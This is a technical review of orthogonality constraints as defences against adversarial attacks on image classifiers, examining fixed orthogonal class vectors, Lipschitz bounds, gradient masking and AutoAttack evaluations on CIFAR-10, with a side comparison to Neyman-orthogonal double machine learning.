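# Orthogonality constraints as a defence against adversarial attacks, and the limits of orthogonal machine learning

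## What is made orthogonal, and what counts as robust

Two vectors are orthogonal when they meet at a right angle. In machine learning, an orthogonality constraint keeps certain vectors or matrices inside a model at right angles to one another. Researchers use such constraints to defend image classifiers against adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to an input that make the classifier get it wrong. Statisticians and economists use "orthogonal" in a different sense. In orthogonal machine learning, also known as double machine learning, an analyst estimates a quantity, such as the effect of a price on sales, using an equation chosen so that small errors in the supporting models have little effect on the estimate. Both approaches aim to limit the effect of small perturbations, but the kinds of perturbation and the guarantees differ.

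### Adversarial examples and budgets

An image classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. Xu, Li and Yang (2021), in *An Orthogonal Classifier for Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, split a classifier network into two parts. The encoder f turns the input x into a feature vector f(x), a list of P numbers. The output layer is a linear map that computes the scores Wᵀf(x) + b from these features. Each column of the matrix W is the class vector of one class, and a class gets a high score when the features point along its class vector. Much of their work uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. Their CIFAR-10 network has P = 64, so its output layer has ten class vectors in a 64-dimensional space.

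An adversarial example is an input x′ that is close to a natural input x but that the classifier misclassifies. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the systematic study of such inputs to two groups working independently in 2013 and 2014. One of the groups coined the name after finding the weakness in deep image classifiers. Brau, Piras and colleagues also note that adversarial perturbations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. Random noise is therefore a poor test of robustness, and adversarial examples have to be searched for deliberately.

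A norm measures how far an altered image is from the original, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest distance allowed. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker shift every colour value in the image by up to 8 steps. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Work on provable defences usually sets the ℓ2 budget at 36/255, or about 0.14. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) chose that figure in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* so that the set of allowed changes would have roughly the same volume as under an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) describe in *RobustBench* uses 8/255 for ℓ∞ but 0.5 for ℓ2, about three and a half times the usual ℓ2 budget for provable defences.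 Its ℓ2 scores are therefore not comparable with those in papers on provable defences.

A result in one norm also cannot be converted into a result in the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Shifting all of them by 8/255 produces a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, about twelve times the ℓ2 budget of 36/255. Conversely, an attacker with that ℓ2 budget can shift a single value by 36/255, more than four times the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) proves that when the two sets of allowed changes have equal volume, the share they have in common goes to zero as the dimension grows. For images the size of CIFAR's, the bound on that share is 10⁻⁵⁷⁸.

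### How attacks and defences work

In the standard white-box setting the attacker knows the network's architecture and its weights. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, lay out the usual procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker first chooses a loss L, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Starting from a random point within the budget, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, takes a step uphill, and projects the result back into the allowed set:

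xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α·g)

Here α is the step size and g is the direction of steepest ascent. For an ℓ∞ budget, g is the sign of the gradient at each pixel value, and the projection clips any value that has changed by more than the budget allows. The attacker repeats this step tens or hundreds of times.

Adversarial training uses the same attack during training. Ordinary training looks for weights that minimise the average loss on the training images, whereas adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the budget around each image. Nobody can compute that worst loss exactly for a real network, so adversarial training approximates it with PGD and comes with no guarantee. The method has still held up, and the best empirical result on CIFAR-10 that Brau and colleagues report, 74% robust accuracy, comes from adversarial training on 300 million generated images.

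Most other empirical defences have performed poorly, often because of gradient masking. A defence masks gradients when it makes them useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The loss surface may be flat, jagged or noisy, so PGD fails to find those examples and the defence looks strong. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

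They also listed three symptoms. Iterative attacks are more powerful than one-step attacks, so if a one-step attack does better, the iterative search is probably stuck. If attacks that don't use the gradient beat attacks that do, the gradient is misleading. Any classifier should fail completely when the attacker can change the image without limit, so a defence that survives such an attack has only made the search fail.

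Rounding alone can cause masking. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but makes the network so confident that the gradient of the usual loss (cross-entropy) rounds to zero. One CIFAR-10 network with this problem kept 79.67% accuracy against a PGD variant using cross-entropy, but 41.16% against the same variant using a loss unaffected by the scale of the scores.

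Their remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with each of the losses just described. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

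### Empirical and certified accuracy

Ideally, robustness would be measured as the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right under *every* perturbation within the budget. Computing this share exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues note, and impractical for large ones, so researchers bound it from above and below.

Empirical robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right after a stated attack. It is the upper bound because a better attack might succeed where the stated one failed. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an input as lost if any of them succeeds. Adding a fifth could only increase the number of lost inputs or leave it unchanged, so for a fixed network and budget, the best available figure can fall but not rise as attacks improve. The best-known adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a reported robust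 accuracy of 47.04%, which fell modestly to 44.04% under AutoAttack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) stresses how sensitive such measurements are to the attack's configuration.

Sometimes the correction is large. A 2024 defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere feeds a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines the predictions of several layers with an elaborate voting rule. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) measured its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 61.8% under AutoAttack at 8/255. They then replaced the voting rule with a plain average, attacked that simpler network, and used the resulting images against the original defence. They also averaged the gradient over many random draws, took more steps and used a different loss. Together, these changes reduced the accuracy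 to 11.3%. They used only 100 test images, but sampling error does not explain a fall of fifty points.

An attack gives a valid upper bound on robust accuracy only if its perturbations stay within the permitted size. An earlier version of that evaluation had a bug that let perturbations grow to ten times that size, so its results were wrong.

Zhang and colleagues used an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for a particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues used such attacks to circumvent thirteen published defences, even though the defences' own authors had already tried some adaptive attack on almost all of them. They concluded that no automatic procedure can replace designing such attacks by hand. I therefore treat AutoAttack as a minimum standard, as Croce and Hein do.

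Certified robust accuracy, the lower bound, is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and whose answers are proven not to change under any perturbation within the budget. Both conditions are needed because the proof shows only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the proof and the software are sound, no future attack within the budget can reduce accuracy below this bound. The two bounds are occasionally close. Croce and Hein tested a network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, that had a certified accuracy of 93.32% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies within that 0.64-point range. The gap is usually much wider because certificates tend to underestimate robustness, especially for networks that were not trained with certification in mind.

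### Right angles and the Lipschitz constant

Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when the products of their matching entries add up to zero. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3) the sum is −12 + 12 = 0. Both vectors have length 5, so dividing each by 5 and using the results as columns gives an orthogonal matrix Q with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). In general, a square matrix Q is orthogonal when QᵀQ is the identity matrix, meaning that its columns have length one and are at right angles to each other.

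Multiplying by Q rotates the plane and preserves every length. A change of (0.1, 0) in the input becomes (0.06, 0.08) in the output, which still has length 0.1. By contrast, a matrix A that triples the first coordinate and halves the second turns (0.1, 0) into (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.1) into (0, 0.05). Random noise would change both coordinates, but an attacker would put the whole allowed change into the first.

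The Lipschitz constant measures this worst case. It is the smallest L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. For A it is 3, and for Q it is 1. The Lipschitz constant of any linear layer, in the ℓ2 norm, equals the matrix's largest singular value, the biggest factor by which it stretches anything. All the singular values of an orthogonal matrix equal 1.

This matters in deep networks because a network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. With twenty layers, a constant of 3 per layer gives a bound of about 3.5 billion, which is too large to be useful. If the layers are orthogonal, the bound is 1, provided the nonlinear functions between them do not magnify changes. The common ones do not.

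All of this concerns ℓ2 length, which an orthogonal layer controls directly. The layer controls ℓ∞ size, the largest absolute entry, only indirectly. For example, Q turns the change (0.1, 0.1) into (−0.02, 0.14), which has the same ℓ2 length but a largest entry of 0.14 instead of 0.1.

A classifier's robustness depends on both its Lipschitz constant and its margin, the score of the top class minus the score of the runner-up. A small constant is not enough by itself, since a network that gives every class nearly the same score also has one. Brau and colleagues plot both for a single CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a seemingly comfortable margin of 10.2 on that image but lost all of it within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

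### Five uses of the word

Researchers have applied orthogonality to quite different parts of a learned system:

| What is orthogonal | The perturbation it is meant to withstand | The kind of claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Class vectors in the output layer | An attacker's change to the input that moves the features towards another class | Empirical robust accuracy |
| Features | An attacker's change to the input, as it appears in the feature vector | Empirical robust accuracy |
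| Gradients of different models | An attacker's change that works on one model and carries over to the others | Empirical robust accuracy |
| Every layer | Any change to the input within an ℓ2 budget | Certified robust accuracy, given a large enough margin |
| An estimating equation | An error in an auxiliary model | A theorem about the estimate in large samples |

Class vectors at right angles keep the classes well apart in feature space, but they don't limit the encoder. If the encoder magnifies a tiny change in the pixels a hundredfold, the distance between classes may not help. Constraints on features alone don't limit this magnification either. If two models have orthogonal loss gradients, a small step along one gradient leaves the other model's loss unchanged, to a first approximation. The approximation fails for larger steps, and an attacker can target all the models at once anyway.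 The robustness of these defences therefore has to be measured. The constraint bounds the effect of an arbitrary pixel change on the scores only when every layer is orthogonal.

The estimating equation belongs to a different branch of mathematics. *Orthogonal Machine Learning* (Mackey, Syrgkanis and Zadik, 2018) uses the running example of a seller who wants to know how price affects demand. Many other features of the market influence both price and demand, and the analyst has to model those influences first. These models are called nuisance functions because the analyst needs them to estimate the effect of price but has no interest in them otherwise. An estimating equation is Neyman-orthogonal when its expected value has zero derivative with respect to the nuisance functions at their true values. Small errors in the nuisance models then affect the estimate only through their squares or products.

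With 10,000 observations, the unavoidable sampling error of an estimate is on the order of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. If a nuisance model is off by 0.1, that error would swamp the sampling error if it passed straight through, but orthogonality leaves only an error on the order of its square, 0.01. This is why the standard result, which Mackey and colleagues set out to improve, requires only that the nuisance errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of observations. The final estimate then behaves almost as if the analyst had known the nuisance functions.

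Even a perfectly Neyman-orthogonal equation gives an analyst no protection against someone who tampers with the records, mainly because the derivative that vanishes is with respect to the nuisance functions. The derivative with respect to the data can be arbitrarily large. The error in a nuisance model is also just what remains after fitting it to data, and nobody chooses it to do damage. Finally, the condition holds on average over the data and for small errors near the truth, whereas a Lipschitz bound covers every input and a change of any size.

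## Building a classifier with fixed orthogonal class vectors

A network normally learns its class vectors together with its encoder, with no restriction on the vectors' lengths or the angles between them. Xu and colleagues instead fix the class vectors before training, at right angles to each other and with equal lengths. The encoder then has to learn to put each image's features near the vector for its class. The idea is that widely spaced classes are harder to confuse, so an attacker should need to change the image more. But this also depends on the encoder, which the design does not constrain.

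### The design, step by step

The score of class i is wᵢᵀf(x), leaving out the constant b, which has little influence on predictions. This equals the length of wᵢ times the length of the feature vector times the cosine of the angle between them. A class with a long vector can therefore win even when the features point well away from it, and its features can settle close to a boundary. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues give every class vector the same length s. The squared distance from the features to a class vector is then

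‖f(x) − wᵢ‖² = ‖f(x)‖² − 2wᵢᵀf(x) + s²

Only the middle term differs between classes, so the class with the highest score is also the one whose vector is nearest to the features.

The design has two objectives. The first is to keep the features within each class compact, so the encoder minimises the average of ‖f(x) − w_y‖², where y is the correct class. The second is to make the smallest distance between any two class vectors as large as possible. This doesn't depend on the images, so the designer can choose the class vectors before training.

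The construction needs a feature dimension P that is a power of two, P = 2ᵀ. It starts from the single number M⁽⁰⁾ = s/√P and doubles the matrix T times. Each doubling places four copies of the old matrix in a square and flips the signs of the top right copy:

M⁽ᵗ⁾ = [ M⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, −M⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ ; M⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, M⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ ]

The first K columns of the final matrix become the vectors of the K classes.

Take P = 4, s = 2 and three classes. The starting number is 2/√4 = 1. The first doubling gives the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), and the second gives:

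| w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each column has length √4 = 2, and any two columns are orthogonal. For example, the products of the entries of w₂ and w₃ sum to 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. The squared distance between w₁ and w₂ is 2² + 0 + 2² + 0 = 8, which is 2s². An image with features (0.8, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2) gets the scores 4.0, 0.6 and 0.2, so the classifier assigns it to class 1 with a margin of 3.4. Adding any multiple of the unused fourth column to those features would not change the scores.

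The class vectors are scaled columns of a Hadamard matrix, which has ±1 entries and orthogonal columns. In the CIFAR-10 network, with P = 64 and s = 10, every entry of a class vector is +1.25 or −1.25, and the ten classes use ten of the 64 columns.

Training then updates only the encoder, which must produce negative features to reach w₂. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so Xu and colleagues use a variant called PReLU that lets scaled negative values through. They also widen their MNIST network from 200 features to 256 to get a power of two. Freezing the output layer lowers accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images only slightly, from 93.27% for an ordinary network to 92.62%.

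An optional second version adds adversarial training. Its loss is the average over the training images of

(1/P) · { α‖f(x) − w_y‖² + (1 − α) · max ‖f(x′) − w_y‖² }

where the maximum runs over all images x′ within the ℓ∞ budget around x. The weight α sets the balance between natural and attacked images, and α = 1 gives back the basic design. As in ordinary adversarial training, PGD approximates the maximum, here with ten steps. Xu and colleagues found that values of α between roughly 0.1 and 0.4 worked best. Training with α = 1 takes minutes where the adversarial version takes hours, but the adversarial version has a different cost as well. At α = 0.2, accuracy on unattacked images falls to 81.21%.

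### Earlier fixed output layers

Freezing the output layer began as a way to save memory and computation, not as a defence. In *Fix your classifier*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018) replaced the learned output layer with fixed orthonormal vectors and found almost no loss of accuracy: 93.14% against 93.03% on CIFAR-10, and 75.3% for both versions of a 50-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They also proposed using Hadamard matrices, whose entries are all ±1, so that multiplying by them needs only additions and changes of sign.

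Pang, Du and Zhu (2018) made the link to robustness in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*. They modelled the features of each class as a normal distribution around a class mean, with the same spread in every direction. If the classes are equally common, the best rule under this model is to pick the class with the nearest mean. They measured robustness as the expected distance from a random example to the boundary between two classes, using the pair for which this distance is smallest. When the means are far apart, this expected distance is very close to half the distance between the pair's means.

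They then considered where to place the means. If the K means sum to zero and the longest has squared length C, half the smallest distance between any two is at most √(KC/(2(K−1))). The means reach this limit exactly when all have squared length C and every pair has inner product −C/(K−1). They then form a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three means and a regular tetrahedron for four. *POUR* (2025) states the same optimum in terms of angles, with the simplex as the only arrangement, up to rotation, that maximises the smallest angle between class vectors.

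Their algorithm builds the simplex one vector at a time. The first vector lies along the first axis. For each later vector, the algorithm chooses coordinates one by one to give the required inner product with every earlier vector, then sets a last coordinate to make the vector's length one. Finally, it multiplies all the vectors by √C. C = 100 performed best in cross-validation on CIFAR-10, which is why Xu and colleagues use s = 10.

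The 2018 network still trained its encoder with cross-entropy. In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) replaced it with half the squared distance to the fixed centre. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between scores, so an encoder can keep lowering it by pushing features further out, which spreads each class's features thinly. The squared distance is smallest at the centre. Pang, Xu and colleagues argued that a robust classifier needs more training data than an accurate one, and that packing features tightly would give each point enough neighbours.

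They also tried placing the centres at random on the sphere. Under their own PGD attack, accuracy was 18.4% with random centres, 24.8% with the simplex and 3.6% with cross-entropy, so most of the apparent gain came from the squared-distance loss rather than the simplex's angles. Tramèr and colleagues later designed an attack specifically for this defence, which reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

### The unused-feature problem

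With ten classes and 64 features, the simplex algorithm gives at least 54 features a weight of zero in every score. Xu and colleagues call this structural redundancy and argue that it can make a network underfit. Their dense matrix gives every feature a weight of the same size.

To test the argument, they trained a small network for ten epochs on the first 2,000 MNIST images, shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. A linear encoder turned the 16 pixel values into P features. Averaged over five runs, the accuracy of the simplex version stayed flat as P grew, while that of the dense orthogonal version rose.

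I don't think this result supports their explanation. A linear encoder followed by a linear output layer is a single linear map from 16 pixels to 10 scores, which has 160 coefficients whatever P is. Once P is at least 10, both sets of class vectors allow exactly the same decisions, so the flat line can't come from a lack of capacity. *An Impossibility Result for ETF Target Geometry* (Sezer, 2026) proves that, for a linear layer fitted by least squares, simplex and orthogonal targets give identical predictions for every input, whatever the dimension of the targets. The rise with P must have some other cause, such as the starting weights or the short training run.

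The zeros also depend on the choice of coordinates. Multiplying the simplex vectors by a dense orthogonal matrix rotates them, which fills in the zeros and preserves every distance. The dense design's ten vectors span only ten of the 64 dimensions, so changing the features in any of the 54 directions orthogonal to them affects no score. In a deep encoder, each feature is a different nonlinear function of the image, and a zero weight discards that function. The dense layout could still help there, but a linear test can't show whether it does.

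### Orthogonal or simplex?

Orthogonal vectors are not the best possible solution to the between-class objective. Their squared distance is 2s², while the simplex reaches 2Ks²/(K−1). For the three-class example with s = 2, that is 8 against 12. The gap closes quickly as classes are added, as the values for s = 10 show:

| Classes K | Squared distance, orthogonal | Squared distance, simplex | Angle between simplex vectors |
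|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 300 | 120° |
| 10 | 200 | 222.2 | 96.4° |
| 100 | 200 | 202.0 | 90.6° |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200.2 | 90.1° |

Even the ten-class gap is mostly a matter of scale. Subtracting the average of all the class vectors from each of them turns an orthogonal set into a simplex, a fact that *Optical-Guided Neural Collapse for SAR Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning* (2026) also uses. The subtraction doesn't change the distances between class vectors, and it lowers every class's score by the same amount, so the classifier's decisions stay the same. It does shorten the vectors, from 10 to 9.49 for ten classes, and stretching them back to length 10 produces the extra distance. An orthogonal output layer is therefore a simplex that is about 5% smaller and off-centre. In *Gaussian class-conditional simplex loss for accurate, adversarially robust deep classifier training*, Ali, Migliorati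 and colleagues (2023) put their class centres on the coordinate axes, at equal distances from the origin, so the centres they call the vertices of a simplex are also orthogonal vectors.

Sezer's theorem shows that orthogonal and simplex class vectors are exactly equivalent when the features are frozen. No such theorem applies when the encoder is trained too, but an encoder that can shift and rescale its output can turn one arrangement into the other. When Xu and colleagues varied s from 7 to 13 in their adversarially trained version, a far wider range than 5%, accuracy on unattacked images changed by only half a point. With ten or more classes, the choice between orthogonal and simplex vectors probably matters very little.

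Giving class vectors equal lengths may matter more than spacing them at equal angles, at least when some classes have far fewer examples than others. In an experiment without attacks, Sezer fitted output layers to frozen features of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, with up to 100 times as many images in some classes as in others. Equalising the lengths of the fitted vectors raised accuracy on the rare classes from 7.2% to 39.2%. Forcing equal angles usually lowered accuracy.

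### Many similar classes

A P-dimensional space can contain at most P mutually orthogonal vectors, so the 64-feature network that Xu and colleagues use on CIFAR-10 would need more features for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They also criticise their own design because the assumption that all classes should be orthogonal seems unreasonable for thousands of fine-grained categories. Under that assumption, the vectors for two breeds of dog must be as far apart as those for a dog and a lorry.

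The evidence on accuracy is mixed. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, Hoffer and colleagues found that fixed vectors lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point across three networks. Networks with only 256 or 512 features, too few for 1,000 orthogonal vectors, matched their counterparts with learned vectors. In language modelling, where each of about 33,000 words is a class, random orthogonal vectors gave poor results. Fixed vectors that reflected the similarity between words did much better, though somewhat worse than learned ones.

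Similar classes pose a more direct problem for robustness. Suppose two images of different classes are a distance d apart. To map both exactly to their class vectors when s = 10, the encoder must increase that distance to 14.14, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least 14.14/d. The closer the images are, the more the encoder must magnify the difference between them, and an attacker can exploit that magnification.

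### From features to pixels

The boundary between two classes is the set of points equally far from both class vectors. The class vectors are s√2 apart, so a feature vector that sits exactly on its own class vector is s/√2 from its boundary with any other class. For s = 10, this distance is 7.07, compared with 7.45 for the simplex.

Real features miss their target. If the distance from f(x) to w_y is r, and r is less than s/√2, the distance to the nearest boundary is still at least s/√2 − r. Now let the encoder have Lipschitz constant L. Changing the image by an ℓ2 distance δ moves the features by at most Lδ, so the answer cannot change as long as

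δ < (s/√2 − r)/L

With s = 10 and r = 2, the numerator is 5.07. An encoder with L = 10 would guarantee a radius of 0.51, which is enough for RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5. At L = 100, the radius is 0.05, which is below the smaller budget of 36/255. For the earlier example of twenty layers with a constant of 3 each, the guaranteed radius is about one billionth.

A larger s doesn't by itself increase the radius, because doubling s and every feature also doubles both r and L. The simplex's apparent advantage of 7.45 over 7.07 disappears for the same reason, since an encoder that shifts and stretches its features to fit the simplex increases its Lipschitz constant by the same factor.

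Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) prove the general version in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*. If a classifier's answer doesn't change within ε of an image's features, and the encoder is L-Lipschitz around that image, then the whole network's answer doesn't change within ε/L of the image. They point out that the guarantee is void if the encoder is unconstrained. Pang and colleagues missed this condition in 2018, when they expected the best robustness in feature space to improve robustness in the input space.

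Khan and colleagues try to control L by adding random noise to the training images and penalising the encoder when it magnifies the noise too much. This takes little compute, but it checks only the sampled directions, so they describe their robustness as empirical rather than certified. Making every layer of the encoder orthogonal controls L by construction.

The worst-case loss of Xu and colleagues penalises the largest distance between the features of an attacked image and the correct class vector. If the distance stayed below 7.07 for every image within the budget, the classification could not change, whatever the value of L. Certifying this requires an upper bound on the largest distance, but PGD gives only a lower bound because it finds only some of the bad images. With α = 1, the loss doesn't use attacked images at all.

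### Neural collapse

The lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that a network is fragile, but ordinary networks offer better evidence because they tend towards much the same geometry without any constraint. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho studied networks trained on balanced classes long after they fit every training image. The features of each class shrink towards their mean, and the class means form a simplex once their overall average is subtracted. The class vectors line up with these centred means, and the network in effect picks the class with the nearest mean. They called this neural collapse and suggested that it helps against adversarial attacks.

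Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested that suggestion in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. They trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, until the simplex had formed, and then attacked the training images with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. The networks misclassified every image they had previously classified correctly. Random noise of comparable size hardly disturbed the simplex, but the adversarial changes moved features from near one class mean to near another, which they call "cluster leaping". The class means were as far apart as they could be and r was small, so the vulnerability had to come from the encoder's magnification.

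After adversarial training, natural and attacked training images formed the same simplex, although the attacked ones were more spread out around its corners. But a related method called TRADES, which also trains on attacked images, produced robust networks with no simplex, and their features were about ten times less collapsed. So the simplex geometry is neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. Su and colleagues also confirmed that collapse does not extend to test images, and adversarial training makes this worse. The distance r can therefore be much larger on new images than on training images.

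Researchers have continued to impose the simplex geometry. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) explains that ordinary training may not reach it because the optimiser can lower the loss by enlarging the features and shrinking the class vectors, without improving their arrangement. Fixing the class vectors prevents this shrinking. *3D-ANC* (2025) applies the simplex to recognising objects from 3D point clouds. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) leaves the class vectors trainable but penalises departures from a simplex during adversarial training, so that common classes don't push the rare ones together. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* (2026) uses Hadamard matrices to detect attacks, giving each class a codeword that differs from every other in exactly half its positions.

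*CCAR* (2026) disputes that every feature should be used for every class. It favours a block-diagonal arrangement, which concentrates the features of a class in a block of dimensions and leaves nearly empty regions between classes to absorb perturbations. This is almost the opposite of the dense matrix that Xu and colleagues chose. But rotating the features and class vectors together leaves every score and ℓ2 distance unchanged, so distances in feature space can't show which layout is better. Any difference must come from what the encoder learns with each layout.

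In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) finds that output layers based on distance react less to changes in the features than those based on inner products, and that ordinarily trained networks with a distance-based layer keep more accuracy under attack. But when all class vectors have the same length, the class with the nearest vector is always the class with the highest inner product. Switching between the two rules in the design of Xu and colleagues would therefore not change its predictions, and any gain in robustness would have to come from training the encoder towards fixed targets.

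## Testing an orthogonal output layer against stronger attacks

Fixed class vectors do not stop the encoder from magnifying small changes in the pixels, so the finished network's robustness can only be tested by attacking it. Xu and colleagues ran several attacks. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained only on clean images, had 78.85% accuracy under one attack and 0.00% under another with the same budget. When they added adversarial training, the network did about as well as, or slightly better than, one with ordinary adversarial training.

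### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet32, a standard 32-layer network, for 180 passes through the training images. They compared their method with ordinary training and four kinds of adversarial training. FGSM-AT trains on images attacked with a single gradient step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). PGD-AT, the usual version, uses ten PGD steps here. ALP and TRADES also penalise differences between the network's outputs for an image and its attacked copy, and in TRADES the weight 1/λ scales this penalty.

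Besides PGD and AutoAttack, they used DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the network with a linear function and moves the image towards the nearest class boundary. The table gives accuracy in percent at two ℓ∞ budgets. As before, α = 1 means training on clean images only.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | DeepFool, 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps, 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps, 16/255 |
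|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FGSM-AT | 88.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| PGD-AT | 79.42 | 42.99 | 10.92 | 48.70 | 48.44 | 19.28 |
| ALP | 80.70 | 43.23 | 12.27 | 49.54 | 48.27 | 19.70 |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 1 | 82.22 | 34.62 | 6.15 | 41.83 | 39.93 | 10.70 |
| TRADES, 1/λ = 6 | 74.04 | 40.78 | 14.49 | 44.73 | 45.90 | 21.06 |
| Orthogonal, α = 1 | 92.62 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 32.22 | 78.68 | 61.36 |
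| Orthogonal, α = 0.15 | 80.43 | 44.15 | 12.31 | 51.31 | 48.83 | 27.50 |

### Clean training and gradient masking

Each attack gives only an upper bound, so the figure that matters in the α = 1 row is the lowest, 0.00%, the same as for a network with no defence.

The rest of the row points to gradient masking. PGD and AutoAttack search the same set of images, so the gap of nearly 79 points between them must come from how they search. Replacing 20 PGD steps with 50 smaller ones did not lower accuracy, which went from 78.68% to 78.85%. At double the budget, accuracy under the 50-step attack was still 61.87%. In the ℓ2 norm, at a budget of 0.5, accuracy was 89.61% under PGD. It fell to 0.92% under the C&W attack, which looks for the smallest change that succeeds, and again to zero under AutoAttack.

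The likely cause is the rounding problem described earlier. When an image's features lie close to its class vector, which has length 10, the correct class scores about 10² = 100. The wrong classes score about 0, because their vectors are at right angles to it. Converting these scores to probabilities gives each wrong class about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. PGD normally maximises cross-entropy, and Croce and Hein write the gradient of that loss as

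(p_y − 1)·∇z_y + Σ pᵢ·∇zᵢ

Here z is the scores, p is the probabilities, y is the correct class, and the sum runs over the wrong classes. When the correct class's score is far enough above the others, p_y rounds to exactly 1 in single precision, the usual number format, and the first term disappears. The remaining terms are so small that they can also round to zero. For an ℓ∞ budget, PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic a tiny gradient would work as well as a large one. But the sign of zero is zero, so if the whole gradient rounds to zero, the attack stays where it started. The design produces this gap in the scores by itself, because the loss pulls features onto long vectors at right angles.

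Xu and colleagues report the zeros openly, but still suggest that the clean-trained network may be "an acceptable *temporary* defense method" where accuracy or computing time matters most. It does sacrifice little of either, but it stops only an attacker who runs PGD with an unsuitable loss and tries nothing else. AutoAttack is public, so switching to it takes almost no effort. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used guide to testing defences, calls resistance to attackers who don't know about the defence a bare minimum that doesn't show whether the defence will withstand later attacks. Anyone who relied on the 78.85% figure could be worse off than someone who knew they had no defence.

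### The max-Mahalanobis loss under re-evaluation

This design most closely resembles the max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss of Pang and colleagues, which is the squared distance from the features to fixed simplex centres. Tramèr and colleagues found that an MMC network trained on clean data gave a top score near 0 and other scores near −200. The scores are this far apart because simplex centres of length 10 are separated by a squared distance of 222.

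Dividing all the scores by a large constant lowered the measured accuracy from 24% to 18%, which suggests that the original attack had been failing for numerical reasons. Tramèr and colleagues then replaced cross-entropy with a measure of how close the features were to the centre of a wrong class, and tried each wrong class in turn. This attack reduced accuracy to below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

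Pang and colleagues had also attacked their own loss directly, which left 24.8% accuracy. The untargeted form of this attack pushed the features away from the correct centre but not towards any other class. This can be inefficient, because more than fifty of the 64 feature dimensions don't affect any score. Moving the features along those dimensions increases their distance from the correct centre without bringing the input closer to being misclassified.

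Croce and Hein tested two MMC networks, one trained on clean images and one with adversarial training. The table gives their accuracy under each part of AutoAttack at 8/255:

| | MMC, clean training | MMC, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.52 | 80.89 |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 89.48 | 57.07 |
| PGD with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores | 0.00 | 43.50 |
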